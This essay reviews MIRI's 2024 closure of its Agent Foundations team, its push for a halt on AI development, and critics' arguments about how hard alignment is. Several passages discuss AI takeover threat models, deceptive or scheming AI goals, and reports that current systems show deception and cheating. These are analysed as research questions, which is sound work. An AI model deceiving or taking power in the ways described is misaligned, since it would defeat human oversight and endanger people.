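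The third premise depends mainly on how difficult alignment is, and the date AGI arrives matters less than the attention to it suggests. If alignment will take several generations, it will come too late whether AGI arrives in nine years or thirty, and even the researcher who answered 52 years may have allowed too little time. If it will take about ten years, a small difference in the date could decide whether alignment is solved in time. The difficulty of alignment is much harder to observe than the progress of AI. Anyone could try GPT-4 and see what it could do, but there was no similar way to see how much alignment research remained. MIRI relied on its long experience of the problem and its low opinion of other people's approaches, and many researchers think it is far too confident.

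The case for a halt doesn't depend on that confidence. The same employee pointed out that policymakers can fairly easily confirm that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. They would find it much harder to confirm that a solution is generations away. Scher and colleagues started from a similarly modest premise, arguing that a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify their draft agreement.

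But the modest premise does not justify giving up on research. If researchers have an even chance of solving alignment in time, governments have good reason to slow AI development and donors have good reason to fund the researchers. Only the stronger claim, that research will almost certainly fail, counts against funding it. MIRI can therefore persuade someone to support a halt without persuading them that it was right to end its research programme.

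Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, wrote in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* that the sane response to so much uncertainty was to stop advancing AI capabilities and "think long and hard first". One of her reasons was that researchers were very far from exhausting what they could learn from theory and from experiments on existing algorithms. She values a halt largely because it would give theorists time. She was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because she believed her own agenda would solve problems that MIRI had failed to solve.

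MIRI's leaders also thought a halt would give researchers time. One could defend their choice by arguing that the theory is not urgent now, because researchers can do it during a long halt if governments agree to one, and it will come too late if they don't. This argument works only if the theorists and their knowledge would still be available when the halt began, or if someone could quickly train replacements. That is a considerable assumption, because agent foundations had always needed a rare kind of mathematician.

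### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more radical reason for not funding theory now. They think alignment should wait for people of enhanced intelligence. Yudkowsky has summed up his advice to humanity as to back off and augment human intelligence, rather than back off and solve the problem with a clever theory.

The fullest explanation is in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers of present ability cannot reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that only seems right, though they do not think the problem is unsolvable. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were repeatedly convinced that they had learned to make gold. In most fields, people discover such mistakes from the results, and the mistakes do not kill everyone. People working on superintelligence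 would have to know beforehand that they were right.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is possible because a few people have come close to it. Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it would. They would rather have smarter people do the research than AIs, because people already have ordinary human motives. An AI able to solve alignment would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its solution.

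Human enhancement also addresses a practical problem with a halt. MIRI noted that regulators may struggle to judge when it is safe to resume work on advanced AI. Soares had proposed that researchers pursue human enhancement or whole-brain emulation (simulating a particular person's brain on a computer) instead of building AGI from scratch. He thought the risks would be much lower and success much easier to recognise. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, adds that smarter people might also write better treaties, and that faster progress in medicine and science would leave less reason to hurry toward superintelligence.

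It is doubtful that anyone can do this soon enough. Editing the genes of an adult's brain would act fastest, but Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, lists serious difficulties: the editing tools are hard to get into brain cells, they damage DNA, and the effect would be much weaker than if the changes were made before birth. Changes before birth take a generation. A child born in 2024 would be eight in 2032, the median date in MIRI's poll. A *FAQ* on reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction, accepts that this objection is partly right, because if AGI comes within a decade or two, the new generation would still be children or have barely begun to contribute.

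Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement cannot replace a halt. They write that it is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032", and that enhanced researchers might still need decades. They call the prospects very uncertain and want humanity to explore several other paths too. They admit that a group of unusually brilliant people in charge of building superintelligence might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a carefully designed institution. The plan succeeds only if governments agree on a halt and keep it for decades, biologists make people much smarter, and those people solve alignment.

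On this view, funding theorists now looks unpromising even if governments agree on a halt. Extra time would not help researchers who cannot tell whether they have succeeded, and their smarter successors could probably redo the work quickly. This argument goes further than the claim that time is short, and gives the leaders a reason to close the Agent Foundations team as well as rank it below policy. When MIRI announced the closure, however, it mentioned only the leaders' pessimism about getting significant results in time.

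Still, the view does not make theory worthless. Mathematicians do not need to be smarter than Einstein to check whether the theorem in "Logical Induction" follows from its definitions, though they might misjudge whether the definitions capture what matters about a real AI system. Smarter successors could also start from the existing results, or at least avoid approaches that had already failed. The alchemist comparison is a better argument against trusting a finished solution from today's researchers than against paying them to do preliminary work.

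MIRI did not move the team's money into biology. When a reader asked whether it would support work on enhancing human intelligence, a staff member thought MIRI was more likely to encourage others to do it, and the book's website offers to connect scientists, funders and policymakers. Some people in the field also disagree about whether enhancement should come before alignment research. In a discussion titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, the founder of a gene-editing company wrote that the most likely way to solve alignment was still for smart people to work on it now. He was developing enhancement partly because it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it.

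### Support from outside

Many people who read the strategy update welcomed it. One reader, who had hoped for some time that MIRI would make this change, agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment fast enough, given the speed of AI development. If researchers could not speed up, this reader concluded, someone had to slow the developers down. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to inform the public about existential risks, congratulated MIRI and offered to cooperate. It had measured the effect of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article on readers and thought the numbers were "actually pretty good".

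Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, wrote that he had argued in 2011 and at other times for enhancing human intelligence before attempting alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares now proposed. He recalled that MIRI had disagreed mainly because it was too confident that it could quickly solve the technical problems itself. He suspected that it was now too confident of the opposite. He still supported something like a pause, based on his own estimates. He gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would lose most of its future because alignment failed, and about the same chance that it would lose it in some other way even if alignment succeeded. Together, these imply a total risk of around 75 percent. The second estimate gives Dai a reason for a pause that MIRI does not rely on, since solving alignment would remove only part of the danger he sees.

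Other readers admired MIRI for giving up its own programme. One praised the humility it must have taken for one of the oldest alignment organisations to put policy ahead of research, and guessed that the decision was painful for people who had devoted their lives to a technical solution. The praise is fair, because MIRI had raised money and built its reputation on mathematics and so had a strong incentive to keep reporting progress. Its leaders instead told donors that they no longer expected the work to succeed in time.

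Responding to MIRI's communications strategy, one critic rejected the institute's conclusions but thanked it for being straightforward. The critic put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent and thought MIRI put it above 80 percent. MIRI's supporters also differ about the risk. A reviewer in *Book Review* agreed with the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* after adding "probably" before "dies".

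Most of this support came from online forums whose users already worried about AI, so it is weak evidence of how governments or the wider public would react. A forecast can also be honest and still be wrong. Some of the same readers found the news demoralising and feared that it would discourage young researchers. One of them, who intended to keep working to prevent a catastrophe, did not blame MIRI. This reader thought people should do what they think will work, and should not pretend to have hope in a plan so that others will keep trying it.

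## The case for continuing the research

Some people who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence and want a halt still think MIRI should have kept its theorists. Most of them made their case in comments on MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 or on its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on 14 June, about two weeks before the Agent Foundations team left. Their most important argument is that a halt is worth little unless researchers use the time. This is a strong argument against letting the field disappear, but a weaker one against MIRI's decision, because another organisation could employ the theorists.

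### A halt needs researchers to use it

One reader of the newsletter could see why agent foundations no longer fitted MIRI's focus, but was surprised that MIRI would not sponsor the theorists as a separate group. The reader wrote that the benefit of a pause is that "you use the extra time to do something ...", so an organisation campaigning for one should want people to work on the problems the pause leaves time for. The reader thought this was true even if MIRI's real hope was genetically enhanced children, since MIRI would presumably want to give them as much useful earlier work as possible.

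MIRI's own proposals imply that somebody has to do alignment research during the halt. Under its Technical Governance Team's draft agreement, governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers largely agreed on how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt only that people at current levels of ability can do much of this research.

Wei Dai, who supports a pause, has described how research could get in the way of one. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he was writing about a wider set of unsolved problems than alignment. He feared that a movement to solve them would create people whose "identities, livelihoods, and social status" depend on having good solutions. Such people tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, which would make it harder to build agreement on a pause. He was worried about a movement that didn't admit early on that it might need a long pause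 to succeed.

Dai's worry does not obviously apply to MIRI's former theorists. Jeremy Gillen, who now works with Demski and Garrabrant, agrees with MIRI that delaying superintelligence should generally come before technical research. The worry probably applies better to alignment researchers whose employers are building advanced AI, because a halt would threaten their jobs.

### The cost of rebuilding a field

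Another reader of the newsletter reduced the matter to a formula. There is little point in a year's delay, the reader wrote, if nobody does useful alignment research in that year, so the aim should be to maximise a product:

*useful progress = years of delay × alignment insights per year*

The reader was urging MIRI to argue more with its technical critics, but the formula also applies to paying the team's salaries. As an invented example, suppose that a working field produces one unit of insight a year, and that a field that has disbanded by the time a halt begins takes five years to rebuild and produces nothing meanwhile.

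| Length of halt | Progress if the field survives | Progress if it must be rebuilt | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 units | 5 units | 50% |
| 20 years | 20 units | 15 units | 25% |
| 50 years | 50 units | 45 units | 10% |
| 100 years | 100 units | 95 units | 5% |

The loss is always five units, so it matters less as the halt gets longer. But even in a 20-year halt, it is 25 percent of the work, which could still decide whether alignment is solved in time. If alignment takes 18 units of work, a surviving field would solve it before the halt ended, while a rebuilt field would have completed only 15 units.

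The result changes if the halt has no end date and lasts until the researchers have finished. With 20 units of work to do, a surviving field finishes in year 20 and a rebuilt one in year 25. Both succeed, but disbanding adds five years of waiting. The reader accepted this exception, writing that working only on getting a pause made sense if it would be more or less complete and indefinite. MIRI wants that kind of halt. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan Stewart wrote of stopping frontier AI development for "a very long time", until the world finds some realistic path forward. The reader could not see how such a pause would happen unless far more people came to share MIRI's fears.

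Even then, some of the loss remains, because a halt with no end date can still collapse. If the chance of collapse were 3 percent each year, the halt would have a 54 percent chance of lasting 20 years, but a 47 percent chance of lasting the 25 years needed if rebuilding took five.

Five years is a reasonable guess for training people from the beginning. A reader of the strategy update, who wanted MIRI to try a long training programme before giving up, noted that students commonly spend three or four years on a bachelor's degree and two more on a master's. The size of the field at the start of a halt matters too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, describes how money, researchers and knowledge compound, partly because researchers mentor new ones. It puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of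 the money and staff for AI safety, at 10 to 25 percent a year. If a research field grew at that rate, starting a halt at half the size would keep it three to seven years behind.

MIRI could use the same formula in its own defence. Even if the team produced a tenth of all insights and its closure ended that contribution completely, MIRI would break even if the attention it saved made the expected halt a ninth longer, about 22 years instead of 20. MIRI also stopped employing only part of the field, and several of the theorists were working together again two years later. The actual interruption was therefore probably much smaller than the one in the table, although MIRI could not have known this in June 2024.

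### Few attempts and sudden advances

MIRI's leaders were pessimistic partly because the field had made so little progress. One reader of MIRI's strategy update thought this was poor evidence, since hardly anyone had tried. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them started from similar basic concepts. The reader thought researchers might solve the problem, or at least clear up much of the confusion, within ten years and perhaps much sooner.

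The reader's main example was the search for the ether, the medium that physicists in the late 1800s thought carried light. They searched for decades because they assumed that absolute rest existed. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, even after Einstein published it. So a problem can look impossible to a whole field because everyone in it shares the same mistake. When someone drops the mistake, progress seems sudden to everyone else, as it did with Einstein's 1905 papers or Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

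*Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* argues that one working solution would make ten thousand failed attempts irrelevant, so anyone who claims that no clever solution exists has to rule out every possible one.

These are good reasons not to infer from past failure that the problem is hopeless, but they give much less reason to expect a breakthrough by a given date. People remember Einstein and Darwin because they succeeded, and mostly forget the small groups that worked on a hard problem and got nowhere. Darwin's book seemed sudden to its readers, but he had been developing the theory for about twenty years. Physicists also had experiments that conflicted with the ether, while MIRI thinks that the decisive test of an alignment theory would be fatal if the theory were wrong.

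The argument also gives little support for keeping the team that MIRI closed. The reader wanted more people with different starting points, and suspected that Yudkowsky's early writings, though valuable, got some basic concepts wrong. The Agent Foundations team had worked in Yudkowsky's tradition for years. Someone could accept everything the reader wrote and conclude that MIRI should have spent the team's budget on newcomers from other fields.

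Thoth Hermes, a commenter on LessWrong, made the same criticism in harsher terms, objecting that MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality had given up because they considered their problems too difficult, "rather than concluding they must be wrong about something". Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because MIRI gave its reasons for closing the team in only a few sentences. One reader of the June newsletter said a post-mortem on the research would be very interesting to read.

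### The effect on newcomers

One reader of the strategy update thought MIRI had probably done harm by giving up, because it had severely demoralised many young people who might have worked on the problem. The reader argued that convincing others that a solution is out of reach makes it harder to find one. But the reader saw one benefit in that many people had stopped looking to Yudkowsky and MIRI for answers.

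Some of MIRI's defenders replied that people should not pretend to believe in a plan just to keep others working on it. This is a good defence of MIRI's statements but not of the closure, since MIRI could have been just as frank and still paid for the research. Closing the team may also have discouraged people more than the pessimistic statements did. Yudkowsky and Soares had been writing gloomily for years, but a newcomer could reasonably think that MIRI knew this research better than anyone and would drop it only if it no longer saw any value in it.

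No one knows how many people were put off, and the only evidence that anyone was comes from a few comments by people who already read such forums. There were still newcomers, since AFFINE found thirty participants for its seminar in 2026. MIRI's honesty may also have saved some people from spending years on work they would later have judged hopeless.

### Theory for AI systems to extend

The outside supporter who later helped the team look for a new home wrote an open letter against the separation but never published it. In it, the supporter argued that agent foundations research might be critical and should be ready for a possible "AI assisted research window". This seems to have meant a period in which AI systems can do much of the work of research but cannot yet take over.

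In such a period, unfinished theory could become much more valuable. An AI system that is good at proofs needs someone to give it precise problems. A researcher working on logical induction could ask for a practical algorithm, or for a useful limit on how long its guarantees take to hold, and could verify the answer with proof-checking software. The researcher could not state either problem without Garrabrant and his colleagues' definition of a good reasoner.

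Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody could check an AI's solution to alignment. This objection is less serious for limited mathematical questions, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But checking a proof doesn't show whether its definitions capture what matters about a real AI system. Researchers would still have to judge that themselves, which is a reason to keep people who have practised making such judgments.

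This argument is also hard to reconcile with a halt, because the window would never open if governments stopped AI development before such systems existed. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models, so the theorists would still have whatever help those models could give. The argument works better as a reason to continue the research in case the campaign for a halt fails, as MIRI thinks it probably will.

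### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, made a case for research in her footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, meaning the work it could do better relative to other organisations.

Thiergart wanted different arguments for different audiences. MIRI planned to address the public with largely philosophical arguments. She thought there was a worse shortage of strong technical arguments, ideally with experimental support, for governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and building consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years, or by roughly January 2027.

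Her most specific proposal concerned safety standards. She thought that working out how to use measurements to regulate AI in a scientifically sound way should be a priority for at least the next year or two. She did not want the AI companies to be the only ones producing this knowledge.

She did not say which theoretical frameworks MIRI could draw from agent foundations for this purpose, but Demski and Garrabrant's argument that tests cannot, in general, rule out hidden exceptions gives some idea. A regulator who wants to license models based on test results needs to know what those results can prove. A theorist might help state the further assumptions under which passing a test is good evidence of safety.

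MIRI took up part of Thiergart's advice when it made her one of the first two members of what became the Technical Governance Team. That team has mostly studied how to write and enforce a halt, which is narrower than the programme she described. Her programme would not have preserved the Agent Foundations team's work on tiling or decision theory. Her dissent is closest to the option of giving that team a new focus, which MIRI's leaders considered and rejected.

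### Bensinger's reply and the case for a separate home

Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications staff, answered the reader who had asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not sponsor this research. He wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. Speaking for himself and not for Soares or Yudkowsky, he added that he considered the programme's existence net positive.

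Bensinger did not reject the idea that a halt and research complement each other. He sorted possible projects by whether they concerned alignment and whether they would be valuable with or without a pause, and said MIRI was fairly open to all four combinations. MIRI would take on a promising project if it suited the organisation or seemed unlikely to happen elsewhere. Agent foundations might have met the second condition, since no other institution was ready to employ the theorists in June 2024. Bensinger's answer implies that the leaders did not find the programme promising enough to continue it for that reason.

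Other readers thought the separation could be good for both sides. One felt that advocacy was a very different kind of work from agent foundations. MIRI could take more political risks if it did not have to worry about the effect on the theorists, and the theorists might get money from people who disagree with MIRI's politics. The supporter with the unpublished letter came to a similar view after talking to the team. Another reader advised the theorists not to try hard to agree on an agenda, and to let any common direction emerge from their separate explorations. This would also fit the argument that the field needs more varied ideas.

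Public politics can be a problem for a research group. Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution, the nonprofit that now employs Demski and Garrabrant, offered him a job in agent foundations and later withdrew it. Resolution was concerned that having an early employee with his public political opinions might make it harder to hire other researchers. If one person's opinions can cause this concern, a campaign to shut down the whole AI industry could well have deterred recruits and funders from a theory group inside MIRI.

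The case for housing the research outside MIRI is convincing in the long term, but it does not explain the timing. The theorists had to look for a new organization after MIRI had announced their departure. MIRI's reserves could have paid them for another year while they found a sponsor, a leader and donors. Critics who accept the separation can still fairly object that MIRI carried it out too abruptly.

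### The argument over "What just happened?"

In 2026 Richard Ngo published "What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment" on LessWrong. It opens a series in which he argues that the alignment field set out to advance AI safety faster than AI capabilities, and mostly did the opposite. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims at new scientific concepts, and therefore the only part that is reliably good to promote. A scientific theory can hold far beyond the cases that led to it, and he sees no comparable reason to expect this of research that gradually improves existing systems. Ngo acknowledges that he does agent foundations research himself, though he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

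He also argued that funders had neglected the theoretical approach. By his account, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI. MIRI's share was less than 10 percent. The lack of funding helps explain why so few people have tried the approach, but not why MIRI closed its team in 2024, when it had money.

An early contributor to agent foundations disagreed with Ngo in the comments. This was presumably Vladimir Slepnev, since the commenter claimed credit for the main result in the paper on cooperation between programs. He did not think the subject had much connection with aligning the AI systems companies are now developing. He saw it as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. He loved doing it but disliked overselling it, and he left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding. His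 view carries some weight because he had an incentive to promote his own results.

Another commenter doubted that the subject could ever produce what Ngo hoped for. The commenter wrote that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory must rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions, and that studying human intelligence seemed more relevant. A defender of the field replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, because a messy subject looks much like one that nobody has understood yet, but conceded that some fields have stayed messy. Someone else pointed out that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to looking for such a theory, a tiny effort compared with the work on deep learning.

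Ngo also defended MIRI's plan by saying it had "failed gracefully". He argued that a failed theory does little damage, whereas he blames more practical alignment researchers for helping companies to build more capable models. Several readers asked why a successful theory would not also help those companies. One suggested that expected utility theory had arguably sped up reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, because it gave researchers a meaningful concept of reward. Ngo replied that he had some intuitions about why agent foundations helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, but that this was a deep gap in his argument that he would have to fill. Soares had the same worry as these readers in 2018, when he made MIRI's research private.

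Ngo would also reverse MIRI's order of priorities. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a discussion of his post, reproduces his list of current strategies likely to repeat past mistakes, which includes trying to convince the American government to take AGI much more seriously. He thinks a pause could be extremely good, but that governments could easily carry it out in very bad ways and that almost nobody is thinking clearly about the difference.

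## The case that MIRI is too sure alignment will fail

Other critics reject MIRI's premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, or doubt that anyone can know this. Some also want a pause and fear that MIRI's certainty will discredit the idea. Others think modern AI systems, which learn from human writing, have proved easier to direct than MIRI expected. The critics make a good case that MIRI claims more certainty than its evidence supports. They have not shown that superintelligence would be safe, and several do not claim to have.

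### Wei Dai's warning

Dai suspected that MIRI had gone from being too confident that it could solve alignment to being too confident about how hard alignment is. He thought it unlikely that anyone could be so certain of the problem's difficulty so far in advance. The MIRI arguments he had read had not changed his mind, though he had not read them all and offered to read more. He had also written down specific doubts that, he said, nobody had addressed.

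The two errors Dai alleges are in opposite directions, so he is suggesting that MIRI's leaders judge the difficulty of the problem badly and state their judgments too firmly, not that they are habitually gloomy. They could answer that they expected to solve the problem, worked on it for years and failed, and that this taught them something about it. But when Soares gave up the 2017 programme, he did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Only the difficulty of the subject would be a reason to expect everyone else to fail too.

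Dai also worried about the campaign. He thought it was good for MIRI to report its opinions honestly. But when an organisation tries to change opinion on a large scale, its mistakes also harm other people. If MIRI turned out to be wrong, the public might stop listening to everyone who had called for a pause, including people like Dai who had more modest reasons for wanting one.

### If alignment seems to go well

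Dai described how this could happen. Suppose MIRI spends all its effort telling people that alignment is hard, and researchers then appear to make progress for a few years. Whether that progress is real or an illusion that most people can't detect, MIRI and its allies would lose too much credibility to switch to warning about other dangers from AI.

The LessWrong user orthonormal replied that MIRI should "call it as they see it". The user added that if researchers proved MIRI wrong by making real progress, people ought to trust MIRI less on other subjects and listen more to the organisations that had judged better. A MIRI staff member had already drafted almost the same answer.

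This rule is honourable, but it addresses only half of Dai's case. If the progress was an illusion, MIRI would lose its influence despite having been right, possibly when its warning mattered most. MIRI can be fairly judged by events only if its audience can interpret them. Yudkowsky had complained that civilisation cannot tell whether alignment work is real or bogus, and nobody in the exchange had a solution.

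The staff member also said that MIRI was not relying on a single claim. In his *TIME* article and a TED talk, Yudkowsky had called alignment an open problem without detailing how hard he thought it was. Some people at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares. But MIRI has since tied its reputation more closely to the strong claim by promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Technical Governance Team's more cautiously argued draft agreement has probably reached far fewer people.

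Dai would have used a wider range of messages, including that people are not yet wise enough to be trusted with godlike power, even if alignment succeeds. He admitted he had little idea how a broad audience would react. The staff member thought it would be very risky to turn governments' attention from uncontrolled AI to people misusing AI. A government that believes people can control a superintelligence, and fears that the wrong people will, has a reason to build one first. This is a serious objection to Dai's advice, but without a wider range of messages, MIRI's campaign has few other arguments to use if its main claim loses credibility.

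### Whether language models changed the problem

MIRI developed most of its theory before modern language models existed, and often illustrated it with an agent pursuing a goal someone had written down. A language model instead learns by predicting large amounts of human text, and its developers then train it further to be helpful. Several critics think this difference should have made MIRI more optimistic.

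#### Stating what people value

Matthew Barnett made the most careful version of this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which revisits MIRI's old examples. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky imagined a man trying to rescue his mother from a burning building with the help of a wish-granting machine. He wishes for her to be farther from the building's centre, but doesn't specify that she should arrive unhurt. Both examples show that people's instructions leave out much of what they care about.

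Barnett distinguished between specifying what people value, in a form anyone can use to judge how good an outcome is, and making a powerful AI pursue those values. He argued that MIRI used to consider both tasks hard, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 made the first look much easier. A user could describe a situation to GPT-4, ask whether it was good or bad, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's.

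Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all answered Barnett. They said MIRI had expected that an advanced AI could know exactly what its makers wanted and not care, and had never expected it to misunderstand people. Barnett agreed that this was MIRI's view, but argued that GPT-4 offered a usable statement of human values, which is more than knowledge hidden inside a machine. Bensinger had conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science, and that this changed some of their models.

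One reader thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the answers people give when asked, which GPT-4 could supply. MIRI meant what people would want after a long process of idealised reflection, which GPT-4 could not supply.

MIRI's own records support Barnett's account of the history. Value specification was one of the main subjects of its 2016 machine learning agenda, and by Soares's own grades it made little progress that year. Language models then achieved a good part of it by a method MIRI was not pursuing. This is a reason to trust MIRI's judgments of difficulty somewhat less. But MIRI considers it much harder to make an AI care about human values than to specify them, and Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

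In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4's good behaviour might be fake. He thought it more plausible that alignment carries over to new situations, as many other properties of trained models do. GPT-4 being easy to align did not guarantee that smarter-than-human AI would be too, but he still considered it significant evidence.

#### Evolution or upbringing

Two years later Barnett was much harsher. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked MIRI's comparison of AI training to evolution. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose business a halt would threaten, so they have an interest in MIRI being wrong.

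Their strongest point is that gradient descent can shape a mind more precisely than evolution can. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little information compared with its brain and nothing that it learns during its life. Gradient descent directly adjusts all the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Barnett and colleagues therefore think it has more in common with the way a brain learns than with evolution. For example, a child brought up in a culture where everyone believes it is wrong to lend money at interest will very probably come to believe this too, so the result can be predicted from the training.

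This weakens MIRI's argument, which relies heavily on the example of evolution. But the comparison with a child also assumes a lot, because evolution has already equipped the child's brain to absorb other people's morals, and nobody knows how far a neural network has a similar disposition. Neither comparison can replace direct knowledge of how goals form in a network.

#### Counting possible goals

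MIRI claims that few of a powerful system's possible goals would lead it to care about people. This is a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because most possibilities lead to it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, criticised related arguments about deceptive AI in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk).

The number of possible bad goals shows little unless someone also shows which goals training tends to produce, because gradient descent does not choose a network at random. For example, there are many more ways for a network to memorise its training examples than to learn the pattern behind them, yet training often finds the pattern. MIRI used evolution as evidence of which goals training tends to produce, so its counting argument is only as strong as the comparison between evolution and training.

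Turner was worried because activists and lobbyists were already making requests in Washington based on arguments he thought were unsound. He had once worked on the pessimists' side. He has written that a common misconception about how reward works in training led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about AI systems seeking power.

#### Whether anything could prove MIRI wrong

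Barnett and colleagues also call MIRI's theory unfalsifiable, because they think it makes no clear predictions about AI systems weaker than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, but say its friendly behaviour is poor evidence against it because developers trained the AI to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, they say, but it would be silly to suspect murder without specific evidence.

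However, people know a great deal about why other people share food, and they have no comparable experience with the motives of artificial minds. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, also rejected the claim that it had made no predictions. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, he wrote that it had spent years warning about deception, cheating and unintended drives, and that researchers now see these in existing systems. Such incidents do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides can easily explain them. Barnett and colleagues see familiar human failings in similar incidents, while Yudkowsky and Soares see alien ones.

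MIRI believes the decisive test will come only when an AI is able to take over. If so, MIRI's central prediction could be true but impossible to test safely. But forecasters should be less sure of predictions they cannot test, and MIRI's research leaders are more than 90 percent sure of extinction without a strong response from governments.

Some pessimists instead accept the critics' claim that language models do not contain the hidden, scheming agents that older theories described. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* concludes from this that language models are not general intelligences, and that the older theories will apply to whatever system eventually is. This defends the older theories but weakens one of MIRI's reasons for urgency. If language models provide almost no evidence about AGI, their rapid improvement is poor evidence that AGI is close, yet MIRI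 cited GPT-4 as such evidence in 2024. The conclusion also becomes harder to defend as language models take on more of the work people do.

### Collier's review and the type of AI

Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. She takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but accuses the two of never changing their minds. Around 2008, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand and concluded that its values would be alien and deadly. Developers now create AI systems through training instead, and he has reached the same conclusion.

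Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI when they support their case, and otherwise treat current AI as too different from superintelligence to be informative. She finds this awkward because the existence of quite advanced AI is the best reason to expect much more advanced AI.

#### The reply that the type of AI never mattered

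Sabien told a reader who had quoted Collier's review that Yudkowsky had made guesses about which technology would lead to AGI, some of them wrong, but had never based his case on them. In Sabien's account, the danger depends on how capable a system is and how precisely anyone can set its goals. He said that even a machine built from parts that people fully understood would be hard to align, and that a trained network is harder because nobody understands its parts. He compared the situation to a chess game against Stockfish, in which a spectator can't predict Stockfish's moves but can be confident that it will win.

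This is a coherent answer to the charge that Yudkowsky ignored a change in technology. The chess comparison is less persuasive, because people expect Stockfish to win after seeing it win many games, and nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity.

Another reader thought Sabien was defending an easier claim than the book's. Even if superintelligence is very hard to make safe, it may not kill everyone. A powerful AI might do great harm but leave survivors, make a deal with humanity, or care about nothing and work as a tool. Sabien replied that the two claims do not conflict and that he believes both. They are compatible, but evidence that alignment is hard is not enough to show that everyone would die.

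Some attacks on Yudkowsky's record were careless. One critic said that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still expected symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, to reach AGI before neural networks did. Someone then quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky said the usual systems of this kind would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. In January 2026 the critic added a note admitting they had misremembered important details. Collier claims only that Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years and has since admitted his mistake.

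#### One attempt or many

Collier's other main objection is that MIRI can be certain of disaster only if it assumes a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI below human ability to AI far above it. If AI improves gradually, developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems before they build a dangerous one. She thinks the book hardly defends this assumption of a sudden jump.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title uses the book's initials. He said that the AI in the book's fictional takeover cannot improve itself much until it has won. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Harms agreed that slow progress would help, but said there would still be only one chance to get the first truly dangerous system right. He compared this to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers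 would have learned a lot from earlier space missions, but if their single attempt failed, everyone would die.

In the comments, Collier conceded that her original wording about an intelligence explosion was inaccurate. She still thought that the book's certainty required a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. If a dangerous AI is only a stronger version of its predecessors, what developers learned from controlling them might still apply. She also doubted that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world, because whether it could would depend on how people and other AI systems responded, and on slow work such as laboratory experiments in biology.

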